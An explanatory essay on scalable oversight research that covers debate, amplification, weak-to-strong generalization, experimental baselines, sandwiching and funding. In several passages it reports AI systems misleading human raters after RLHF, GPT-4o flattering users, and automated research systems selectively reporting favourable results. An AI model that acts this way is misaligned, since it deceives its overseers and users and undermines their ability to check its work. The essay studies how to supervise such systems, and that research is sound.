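# Scalable oversight research: its resources, its experiments and why the results are inconclusive

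## What scalable oversight is and how it is tested

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves. Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term in 2016 for the problem of training AI models well with limited human oversight, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from people's limited time to their limited ability. Its definition, which papers still quote, covers supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

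### A report that the reader cannot check

Suppose a company asks an AI model for a hundred-page report on whether a new water-treatment chemical is safe, and pays a careful generalist to rate it. The rater can tell whether the report is clear and answers the question, but cannot rerun the trials or see whether the analysis left out inconvenient ones. If one draft has untidy results and honest caveats, and another has clean results that depend on selective reporting, the rater may well prefer the clean one. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the same difficulty with long reports on public policy or scientific experiments.

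AI-written research can already contain faults that are hard to detect from the finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two systems that run machine-learning projects from start to finish and write up the results. Both systems saw the test scores before choosing which experiments to report, and favoured those that scored well. A language model acting as auditor distinguished flawed projects from sound ones with 51% accuracy when it had only the paper, which is about chance, and with 74% accuracy when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% for this audit. A human expert with only the paper might do better than the model, but would lack the same information.

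The rating matters because developers train on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping a chatbot's behaviour, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. This process rewards correctness only as far as the raters can recognise it. If they reliably prefer the clean draft, training makes clean drafts more common, whether or not the chemical is safe. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) foresaw an agent that maximises reported satisfaction by keeping up fraudulent appearances or manipulating its users.

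A mild version of this occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, a product used by millions. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change in part to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released the update. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

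Experimental evidence for the effect is shakier. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) had paid evaluators check answers to reading questions before and after such training. In one version of the test, approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the study's code for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that the training setup cut the stories so short that in roughly 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and that the model that assigned rewards was not given the story. When they re-ran one setting with these faults fixed and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not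 repeat the human evaluations, and they still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The GPT-4o episode is therefore the better evidence, although clicks from users are a cruder signal than ratings from paid annotators.

### Three proposals

Many tasks don't need scalable oversight, because a program can score the result, as in a game of Go, or a person can judge it, as when deciding whether a photograph shows a cat. Christiano and colleagues were concerned with tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where neither a program nor an unaided person can give a useful training signal. This class of tasks has not shrunk as AI has improved. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that as AI systems take on broader and more complex tasks, automatic rewards capture less of what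 matters, and many of these tasks are too loosely specified for a program to grade.

The three best-known lines of research all started with papers from OpenAI.

Debate is a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, a person or weaker AI model that must decide which answer is correct. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* and argued that it would be useful because lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, a judge who could never have found the flaw in an argument may still recognise it once an opponent points it out.

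Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed amplification later in 2018. It splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to many limited workers, and trains a model to imitate the whole process. The improved model then helps with harder questions.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than that supervisor. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying it with a small model in place of the human supervisor. Their motivating example was an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, whose safety no human reviewer could reliably judge.

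Debate and amplification are meant to improve the supervisor's verdicts. Weak-to-strong researchers instead train a stronger model on poor verdicts and measure how much of its ability it retains. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that there has been progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production, so the evidence about these methods comes almost entirely from experiments.

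### The parts of an experiment

An oversight experiment tests a judge on questions that the judge cannot answer reliably alone. The experimenter knows the correct answers, called the ground truth, and uses them to score the judge. A stronger helper, nearly always an AI model, gives the judge answers or arguments under a protocol, which is a set of rules about who may say what and for how long. The experiment also needs a comparison condition, in which the same questions are answered under a different protocol or with no help, because a score such as 78% is hard to interpret on its own.

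Researchers have to set up experiments so that the judge cannot answer alone. The most common method in debate research has been information asymmetry, in which debaters see material that the judge cannot. The debaters read a short story of several thousand words, and the judge sees only their arguments and some verified quotations. Bowman and colleagues limited reading time instead, giving people five minutes with a story that would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. A third method is to use a less skilled judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) had weaker language models judge a stronger one, on some tasks with text hidden from the judge and on others with everyone seeing the same mathematics or science question.

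Hiding the text from the judge affects what a good result means. A judge who has read three quotations from a story will usually beat a judge who has read nothing, even if the arguments around the quotations are worthless. Kenton and colleagues also consider the hidden-text design artificial, because the long-run gap between people and superhuman AI will probably include reasoning and knowledge as well as access to documents. Some newer work drops this design. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees the whole problem and a proposed answer, then confirms or rejects the answer so that the verdict can serve as a reward in training.

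### What to compare a protocol with

The simplest comparison is with a judge answering alone. In hidden-text experiments, a judge without the text sets a floor, and a judge who reads the text shows roughly how well a fully informed judge of the same ability would do.

Consultancy is a comparison condition in which one adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the adviser but hears from no opponent. A judge who always believes the adviser therefore scores 50%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) credits the condition to Julian Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. Kenton and colleagues explain the even split between right and wrong answers as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell the two apart and the model has no incentive to give one rather than the other.

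In open consultancy, which Kenton and colleagues take from a 2024 proposal by Fabien Roger, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. A judge who blindly trusts the adviser does much better here, because the judge is then right as often as the adviser is. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the adviser picked the correct answer on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of questions without a hidden text and 71% of questions with images.

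A little arithmetic shows how far the choice of comparison can move a result. Imagine a judge who accepts 90% of arguments for correct answers and sees through 30% of arguments for wrong ones. Under consultancy, with the two kinds equally common, the judge's accuracy is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%.

Under open consultancy, with an adviser who is right 84% of the time, the same judge with the same habits scores

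0.84 × 90% + 0.16 × 30% ≈ 80%.

A debate protocol that brought this judge to 70% would score ten points above consultancy and ten points below open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a probably weak baseline because of the even split. Open consultancy's 80% is also flawed, because it depends mostly on the adviser being right. The judge still misses 70% of the adviser's errors, which are the cases supervision is meant to catch.

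### Sandwiching

In all these designs, nobody can score the judge if the task is beyond human ability to check. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model on questions that experts can answer. The model's ability lies between that of the two groups, so the non-experts are in roughly the position everyone would be in with a superhuman system, and the experts can check afterwards whether the supervision worked.

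Bowman and colleagues illustrate the design with medical advice. People without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound advice, and are not allowed to consult a clinician or the medical literature. They keep adjusting their approach until they are satisfied. Clinicians then examine the model's behaviour and compare it with what careful expert supervision would have produced. The researchers revise the oversight method and repeat the cycle, hoping to find one that works the first time without experts checking the result.

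That is expensive, so most experiments take shortcuts. In their own demonstration, Bowman and colleagues let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and used an existing answer key instead of experts. Kenton and colleagues also used an answer key, and replaced the non-experts with weaker AI models to save money and time, so their version had no human participants.

Suppose an experimenter has 200 two-option questions on contract law, with an answer key written by practising lawyers. Non-lawyers working alone get 55% right, little better than guessing. An AI model alone gets 75%. When the non-lawyers can question the model for as long as they like, they get 78%.

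The rise from 55% to 78% would show that the model improves the judges' answers, but not that the judges supervised the model. A judge who copied all of the model's answers without reading its explanations would have scored 75%, so copying alone could account for 20 of the 23 points.

The rise from 75% to 78% is the more interesting comparison because copying the model cannot explain it, but it is also the less reliable one. The model gets 50 questions wrong, and the judges with the model get 44 wrong. The judges may have caught six of the model's errors and otherwise deferred to it, or they may have caught 20 errors and overturned 14 correct answers. The final score is the same, but the judges detected 12% of the model's errors in the first case and 40% in the second. Kenton and colleagues suggest that noticing when the stronger model is wrong may be what matters most for training, but the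 final score does not measure this. The sample is also small. If the judges caught 20 errors and overturned 14 correct answers, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in ten.

An accuracy of 78% against the lawyers' key still means 44 wrong verdicts on 200 questions. A developer who trained on those verdicts would reward the wrong answer more than a fifth of the time.

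The example so far does not test debate or any other special protocol. To test debate, the experimenter would have to run it on the same questions and compare the result with the 78% that ordinary conversation achieved. If debate reached 80%, it would have added two points, but a paper that compared it only with unaided judges could report a gain of 25. Even then, the result would describe the model only as it was when tested. Training a model to persuade the judge might make its arguments more honest or just more misleading. Kenton and colleagues did no such training, and they describe their accuracy figures as a proxy for how debate would fare in training. A good score on contract law questions, which lawyers can mark, would also have to be extrapolated to questions that no lawyer could mark.

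### The puzzle

More than eight years after the first debate paper, experiments have not shown whether these methods would let people supervise a system more capable than themselves. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but that it clearly beat a judge answering alone only where the judge could not see the source text. Burns and colleagues found that strong models regularly outperformed their weak supervisors, but that no method they tried for widening the margin worked consistently in all settings. Amplification did well in its first tests, which used small algorithmic puzzles whose answers a program could compute.

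There are three candidate explanations for the inconclusive results. The underinvestment explanation is that the work had too few people and too little money and compute to produce clear answers. The checkability explanation is that it is hard to build an experiment whose outcome somebody can verify and which is still relevant to the real problem. The method explanation is that the methods help little, or help only under certain conditions.

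## Underinvestment as an explanation, and what was spent

Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the 2018 debate paper, argued in 2019 that research on supervising AI needed people who knew how to run experiments with human participants. In 2026 he argued that it needed theorists, and budgets more in proportion to those of AI developers. Both arguments support the underinvestment explanation, although they imply different ways of spending the money. Grant records and surveys of the field partly show how small the effort was.

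### The 2019 call for social scientists

Debate can work only if judges tend to side with the honest debater even when both debaters argue as well as they can. Whether people do this is a question about psychology, and in 2019 AI models could not help answer it because none could keep up an argument in ordinary language. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed experiments with two human debaters and a human judge instead. These involve no machine learning, but they require someone who can design experiments on people, which most AI safety researchers had not been trained to do.

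The two authors, both then at OpenAI, suspected that judges must pass a threshold for debate to help them. Judges who can follow an argument, and who drop a prejudice once somebody exposes it, should reach better answers through debate than alone. But debate should lead to worse answers if judges welcome anything that confirms a prejudice, because a debater trained to win will learn to supply it. Nobody knew which side of the threshold most people fall on, whether training improves judges, or whether a good judge of one subject is also a good judge of another.

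Irving and Askell modelled the research on the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professional forecasters. Ordinary forecasters who received brief training in probability were still getting better results a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped that a similar programme could find or train "superjudges".

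They had tried some debates themselves, and the results show why they wanted help. In one game, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and one of them lies about the animal. Both can draw rectangles on the image to support their claims, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won in informal play, by forcing the liar to make claims about smaller and smaller regions. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible. People struggle to invent details that fast and an AI system might not, so the honest player's advantage could disappear when AI systems debate.

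Debates between experts were harder to arrange. In a first attempt, on a question in theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so didn't correct it. In a second debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. Every judge who saw the transcript identified the honest debater, but this was a single debate of up to 3,000 words, and the researchers warned readers not to treat it as data. An earlier debate, in which the participants could take back moves, had lasted many hours.

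A proper study would need many such debates, each with a known right answer, a plausible wrong one, and some facts that the judge can check. The debaters must also be good at lying, which most scientists have had little practice at. Each change of task may require new debaters or more training for the old ones. Irving and Askell thought that money could solve part of this, since machine learning was already well funded.

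Statistics add to the bill. Suppose that judges are right with probability p₁ under one protocol and p₂ under another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent judgments under each protocol. A rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350. A rise from 78% to 80%, the gain from debate in the contract-law example, takes about 6,500. Repeated verdicts from one person are not fully independent, which usually pushes the number up. A team that can afford a few hundred judgments can therefore detect a large benefit but will usually miss a small one, and several such teams may report results that conflict even if the protocol works. Lack of money can produce mixed results in this way without anything being wrong with the method.

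Irving and Askell also gave a much larger figure, for training rather than experiments. They could not rule out that aligning a system more capable than people at most work would take thousands to tens of thousands of participants and up to tens of millions of short interactions, which was a reason to start early. OpenAI announced the paper in a post, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), and wrote there that it was starting this research and hiring social scientists to work on it full time.

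### The 2026 argument about theory and scale

Irving later joined Google DeepMind and then became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. In 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Scalable oversight is one part of that problem.

In an interview that June with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, Irving said that in alignment "not much has been tried". The field is at most 20 to 25 years old, and for most of that time very few people worked on it, pursuing only a couple of approaches. He thinks the world has never put its best mathematicians and computer scientists on the problem, so some important results may be fairly easy. He hopes a good mathematical description of how a superhuman system reasons could take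 six months or a year to find, though he doesn't claim to know that.

Irving's main complaint about AI companies is that they do hardly any theory. They trust experiments because experiments have worked for decades, but they can only experiment on the models they have. His example is debate, in which people can argue for hours and trade hundreds of points, while current models lose accuracy after a few turns. Experiments with those models therefore test a much weaker procedure than the one a superhuman system would take part in. Researchers can already study the stronger procedure theoretically, but he thinks too few do.

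Irving told 80,000 Hours that the companies already employ a lot of safety researchers, and that many would do more good in a government or a nonprofit. He therefore objects more to where researchers work and what they work on than to their total number.

He and Resolution's other founders do object to the gap in capital between nonprofits and AI companies, which they say has long held the field back. Even with a first grant of $160m, Resolution does not expect to match the shares that the leading companies give their staff.

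Underinvestment explains one episode in the same interview less well. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes to run debates between people about physics problems. She would find a way for the liar to win, change the rules to prevent it, and try again. This went quickly until liars began to win with long, complicated arguments that contained an error neither debater could locate. The team got stuck, and Irving says there is still no good solution. By his account, the researchers lacked an idea rather than money. More theorists might have found the idea sooner, which is the bet Resolution is making, but a larger version of the same experiment would probably have run into the same problem.

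### Grants from 2018 to 2025

The clearest financial record from the early years concerns Ought, a nonprofit that studied amplification. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) lists three grants: $525,000 in 2018, $1m over two years in 2019 and $1,593,333 in 2020. Good Ventures' *Ought — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives $1,333,333 for the 2020 grant, so the total is either $3.1m or $2.9m. Neither organisation explains the difference. Paul Christiano, who had co-written the debate and amplification papers, also gave Ought his own money, but Open Philanthropy did not publish the amount.

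Even this sum did not all go to research. Ought planned to use the first grant to hire up to four people, probably including a web developer and an operations manager. OpenAI also worked on debate and amplification in these years, but its early safety team left no comparable record of spending.

Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) records a round of $14,459,002 in grants to 24 named recipients. Seven are listed under "techniques for enhancing human feedback", the heading closest to scalable oversight, including Gabriel Recchia and Samuel Bowman of New York University, whose group ran the experiment with short reading times. Open Philanthropy did not say how much each person received. Equal shares would have given the seven $4.2m in total, but the real shares may have been very different, and enhancing human feedback is a broader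 subject than oversight.

In a separate grant, Open Philanthropy gave only $40,000 over three years for a project Bowman led to build a dataset and methods for research on aligning language models. Two other grants, from a set of three, have scalable oversight in their titles: *Princeton University Scalable Oversight Research* and *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research*, at $100,000 each.

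Ought's grants and the two for Princeton and Michigan come to about $3.3m for work that the funder described as amplification or scalable oversight. The true total is higher, because it would include the third grant in that set, Christiano's gift and part of the 2022 round.

Money for AI risk in general had become much more plentiful by then. Open Philanthropy published a list of 25 grants from around the start of 2025, and the 24 with a stated amount total $27.9m. Nearly all the grants were for reducing risks from AI, and they ranged from policy institutes to training camps. None has scalable oversight in its title, though some may have funded it, such as one to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity, a branch of mathematics that debate theorists use.

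### Counting the people

Company teams are harder to measure than grants. Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys technical AI safety each year, gave 29 names for Google DeepMind and 23 for Anthropic in its 2025 review. It offered these as examples rather than full lists, and they cover all kinds of safety research. Zac Kenton, the first author of the 2024 study with weak AI judges, is on the Google DeepMind list. Bowman is on Anthropic's, as are Amanda Askell and Fabien Roger, who proposed open consultancy. The companies had thus hired several people on whom earlier work depended. Counting by institution can therefore be misleading, because a new team at a company may mean a smaller one at a university.

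The same survey, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, estimates that 2 to 20 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) work on weak-to-strong generalization, one of the three main lines of research. Arb Research explains that its reviewers were not specialists in most of the areas, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information, so they could easily have missed unpublished work inside companies.

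For comparison, the survey estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting models by training on their outputs, as the post-training teams at most AI companies do. Even 20 people would be at most 4% of that number.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* instead adds up estimated staff at each organisation and fits a growth curve. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents for all technical AI safety in 2025, with annual growth of 21%. The curve probably understates growth, because the method appears to count an organisation's present staff in every earlier year of its existence. The analysis has no separate total for scalable oversight, which it includes in a miscellaneous category with research on jailbreaks and other subjects.

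The two surveys evidently define safety research differently, since under a shared definition iterative alignment alone would account for more than 500 of the 600 people. The underinvestment explanation depends heavily on which definition is used. Irving told 80,000 Hours that all the leading companies rely on some version of scalable oversight, in which models help supervise the training of other models. By his broad definition, hundreds of people may be doing relevant work. If the term covers only experiments that measure whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model, the number is probably in the tens.

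The British government's alignment team, at AISI, is easier to classify, but its spending is no easier to estimate. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team organised its work around scalable oversight. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The team would break each one into smaller claims, for instance about a debate protocol, so that different researchers could work on them in parallel with proofs or experiments. The team also set out to bring in researchers from other fields, and needed a fund to do so.

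### The growth of 2025 and 2026

AISI launched the fund, called the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with more than £15m from governments, companies and philanthropists. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners had brought the total to £27m by early 2026, when AISI announced the first grants. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

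The largest new contribution was £5.6m ($7.5m) from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would let the fund support more projects that had already passed expert review. This is some of the best direct evidence of a shortage of money, because reviewers had found more good proposals than the fund could otherwise have paid for.

The share of the £27m that will go to scalable oversight is unknown. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1m, and the recipients work in fields as different as economics and cognitive science. UK AISI described three projects in detail. In the first, from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, which is close to an oversight protocol. The second applies the economics of incentives to AI systems. The third aims to make the results of training more predictable, a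 problem that has little to do with judges.

Resolution is a bigger change. Researchers from AISI's alignment team joined with Timaeus, a nonprofit that develops mathematical theories of how neural networks learn, to launch it in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that they renamed it Resolution two weeks later because a friend's start-up was already called Sequent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called its programme a portfolio of "under-resourced research bets" in his newsletter (*Import AI 461*, 2026).

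Resolution's founders had hoped to raise $100m to $150m at first. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, granted them $160m. Of this, $108m is a base grant, a small part of which Resolution will pass on to other groups. The remaining $52m depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. About 18 months earlier, the same funder had given Timaeus $1,557,000, roughly a hundredth as much, for operating expenses.

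Scalable oversight is one of six initial research areas that Irving listed for 80,000 Hours, alongside learning theory, complexity theory, the study of AI personas, the theory of rational agents, and philosophy. He said the areas need not be the same size. An equal share of the base grant would be $18m, more than five times the $3.3m in earlier grants that the funder had labelled as amplification or scalable oversight. The real share could be much lower, or higher if the complexity theorists mostly study debate.

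| Period | Recipient or team | Known resources | Part for scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | OpenAI's early safety team | No separate figure | Unknown |
| 2018–2020 | Ought | $2.9m–3.1m, plus a gift from Christiano | Most of the research, but the grants also paid for general costs |
| 2022 | 24 named recipients, including Bowman | $14.5m | Unknown; seven worked on human feedback |
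| 2022 | Bowman's dataset project | $40,000 over three years | Unknown; described as alignment research |
| Undated | Princeton and Michigan | $200,000 | All |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind and Anthropic | At least 29 and 23 safety staff | Unknown |
| 2025 | Weak-to-strong researchers everywhere | 2–20 full-time equivalents | All |
| 2025 | AISI's alignment team | No separate figure | Large; the team's work centred on it |
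| 2025–2026 | Alignment Project | Over £27m (about $36m) | Unknown |
| 2026 | Resolution | $108m, plus $52m conditional | One of six areas; split unknown |

### What more money should show

If underinvestment explains the inconclusive results, results should become clearer, though not necessarily more favourable, as this money is spent. A proof that a whole family of debate protocols must fail would be a clear result, and so would a large study that found no benefit. Irving and Askell argued that a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expected the problem to get harder as AI improved. Irving says that Resolution will publish the obstacles it finds as readily as its successes.

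The new money is not a good test of the 2019 argument, however. If evidence about human judges is still thin in 2029, most of the money will have been spent on other work. Resolution plans to spend heavily on theory and on AI systems that can search for proofs and run experiments, and it has ruled out large training runs. Irving did not list studies of human judges among Resolution's research areas. Some of the Alignment Project's grants go to cognitive scientists, who may run such studies, but nobody has announced a programme of the size that Irving and Askell had in mind.

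Resolution's founders chose 2026 partly because AI models had become good enough to help with mathematical research. Better models also make better debaters, so if a debate study in 2028 gets a clear result where earlier ones did not, it will be hard to tell whether the larger budget or the better models made the difference. Researchers could separate the two effects by running a large study with old models or a small one with new models, but neither would appeal to a team that wants to make progress quickly.

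The main weakness of the underinvestment explanation is that funders may have spent little because the early results gave them little reason to spend more. Open Philanthropy said publicly in 2018 that the official responsible for Ought's grant expected to favour renewal if the research looked impressive to him and his advisers, and that he considered other measures less important.

The grant record doesn't clearly support either side. The first grant was small before there were any results to judge, and the funder's stated reasons included trust in Christiano's enthusiasm for the plan. The next two were larger, so early findings did not deter the funder. Resolution's grant came without any breakthrough in oversight, so funding did not simply follow results either. In the years between, grants labelled as oversight stayed small while spending on AI risk grew. The funder may have lost faith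 in the methods, or it may have received few good proposals. Experienced researchers who could lead a new group were scarce, and Resolution's founders say they still are.

A lack of money is a less convincing explanation for AI companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all employed people who knew this research well, and a study with several thousand human judgments would have cost them relatively little. OpenAI also pledged 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team. Irving's remark about the companies' faith in experiments may explain why they neglected theory, but it doesn't explain why they didn't run such a study, since a debate with human judges is an experiment. Either they had more urgent uses for their researchers' time, or they did not expect to learn much from it.

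Irving gives one reason companies might have expected little from spending on oversight. He told 80,000 Hours that when a company makes a mistake in training a model to be more capable, it gets a weak model, notices and tries again. A mistake in alignment may produce a model that looks fine until it is too capable to correct. Companies can therefore tell whether spending on capabilities worked, but they often can't tell whether spending on oversight did.

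## Uncheckable outcomes as an explanation

According to the checkability explanation, even a company that paid for several thousand human judgments would have trouble choosing the questions. To score a judge, the experimenter must know the right answers, so some person, program or later event must have settled the questions. But scalable oversight is for questions that nobody can settle, such as whether a superhuman system's research contains a flaw that every reviewer would miss. The experimenter can record the judge's verdict on such a question but can't tell whether it is right.

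Every experiment therefore uses stand-in questions, and good ones are hard to find. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that had verifiable answers, that lay people could form an opinion on, and that resembled the questions oversight is meant for. They found that these criteria conflict, because people hold their strongest opinions on subjects such as politics, where there is often no agreed answer. They eventually wrote pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. No specialist checked the statements. One statement labelled true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which a specialist might dispute, depending on what counts as an organ.

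The supply of usable questions also shrinks as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* surveyed existing tests before its experiments and found that most were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys. The researchers chose programming problems and visual logic puzzles, whose answers a program can mark. Automatic marking makes the measurements trustworthy, but a developer who has such a program doesn't need a judge. The researchers hypothesize that their findings carry over to less clear-cut subjects, but say this is untested.

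### Ways to handicap a judge

Once the experimenter has an answer key, the judge must be worse than the helper at answering the questions. Researchers have four main ways to arrange this.

| Device | Source of the right answer | What the judge lacks | What the device fails to represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | The text | Access to the text | Questions that stay hard with all the material in view |
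| Time limit | The text, read at leisure | Time | Work that nobody could check even with more time |
| Non-expert judge, expert questions | Experts or reference works | Specialist knowledge | Questions beyond the experts |
| Weaker AI judge | Existing answer keys | General ability | Human judgement, and helpers more capable than any person |

Hidden-text studies such as *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) test judges on material they could have understood for themselves. When Kenton and colleagues gave judges the text, every judge model, including the weakest, did best by just reading it and answering. Giving judges the document therefore removes their handicap, but no such document exists for the question of whether a superhuman system's plan is safe.

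A time limit has a similar weakness. Bowman and colleagues' participants could understand everything on the page and would have needed only another 10 to 25 minutes to read the story properly. They were short of time, as busy reviewers often are. The design is therefore closer to the 2016 version of the problem, in which oversight is scarce, than to the version Bowman and colleagues focus on, in which the overseer's ability is limited.

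The non-expert judges in Carro and colleagues' study lacked the knowledge to answer the expert questions on their own. Before they read any arguments, they were right about 48% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. But the questions were simple for anyone who knew the field. They were hard because the content was unfamiliar rather than because they required long chains of reasoning, so a judge could often get one right by learning a single fact. Somebody already knew that fact, which would not be true of a discovery that only an AI system had made.

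AI judges are cheap, but it is hard to ensure that they don't already know the answers. Carro and colleagues' AI judges were right about 80% of the time before any debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. To make the judges start out wrong more often, the researchers instructed them to hold a false belief but revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model may treat these instructions as contradictory. If so, its final verdict may depend on how it reconciles the instructions as well as how it weighs the arguments.

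Nobody knows how much weaker than the debaters an AI judge should be. Kenton and colleagues used four judge models but gave little weight to two of them when interpreting the results on questions without a hidden text. One seemed to them too weak to learn much from a debate, and the other was the same model as the debaters. These reasons are sensible, but a reader who disagreed with them could draw a different conclusion from the same data.

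*Tampered ML* (2026) describes another way to get right answers, which is to plant one flaw in each machine-learning research proposal. The researchers asked AI models to choose between the damaged and undamaged versions. Leading models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the two versions affected their choices. The researchers regard their accuracy figures as optimistic, because a real proposal may have several interacting flaws and has no undamaged copy for comparison.

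### Why a quotation is not a chain of reasoning

Much of the evidence for debate depends on the hidden text. For example, a story might describe a freighter captain who turns back to port. One debater says that the fuel was leaking, and the other says that the crew had threatened mutiny. The honest debater quotes the line in which the engineer reports an empty tank, and software confirms that the line is in the story. The judge hasn't read the story but easily understands the sentence, so one quotation provides all the access the judge needed.

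The same judge could instead be shown all forty steps of a mathematical proof. One debater says that step 23 applies a theorem to a case it doesn't cover. The other says that the theorem does cover the case, for a reason that sounds just as technical. Quoting the proof doesn't help, because the judge can already see it but can't tell whether the theorem applies.

Some invented numbers show how misleading the first result could be. Suppose that 70% of questions about stories have a decisive quotation, which the judge always recognises, and that the judge guesses on the rest. The judge's accuracy is

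0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%.

If only 10% of disputes about proofs have anything so decisive, the same judge using the same protocol scores

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%.

The 85% mostly measures how often stories contain a decisive sentence.

A supporter of debate could reply that skilled debaters would break the dispute over step 23 into smaller and smaller claims until they reached one that the judge could check. That may be true, and experiments on debate need to test it. With a hidden text, however, debaters can often win without breaking the dispute down. One of Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks used very hard science questions, but the hidden article explained the answer, so the debaters could quote the explanation. Across their tasks, three rounds of debate also helped judges no more than one round did, which suggests that the debaters did little to narrow their disputes.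 This may partly explain why results on hidden-text questions have been more favourable than others.

### How the comparison can decide the result

Even with a perfect answer key, a protocol can look good or bad depending on what it is compared with. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with a deliberately useless protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. The model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose the right side on over 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so a judge using OpenTrust would be right just as often without supervising anything.

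The usual comparisons, with an unaided judge or with consultancy, have the opposite fault of being too easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring how far a protocol rewards truth-telling instead. Their agent score difference is

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false),

where p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after hearing a helper argue for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after hearing a helper argue for that. These come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to one. If a judge believes a truthful helper with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is about 0.29. Zero means that lying pays as well as telling the truth, which is what OpenTrust gets.

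The agent score difference resolves the earlier puzzle of the judge who accepted 90% of correct arguments and 70% of wrong ones, and who looked much better under open consultancy than under consultancy. If we treat those acceptance rates as probabilities, the difference is log 0.9 − log 0.7, or about 0.25, in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how often the helper is right.

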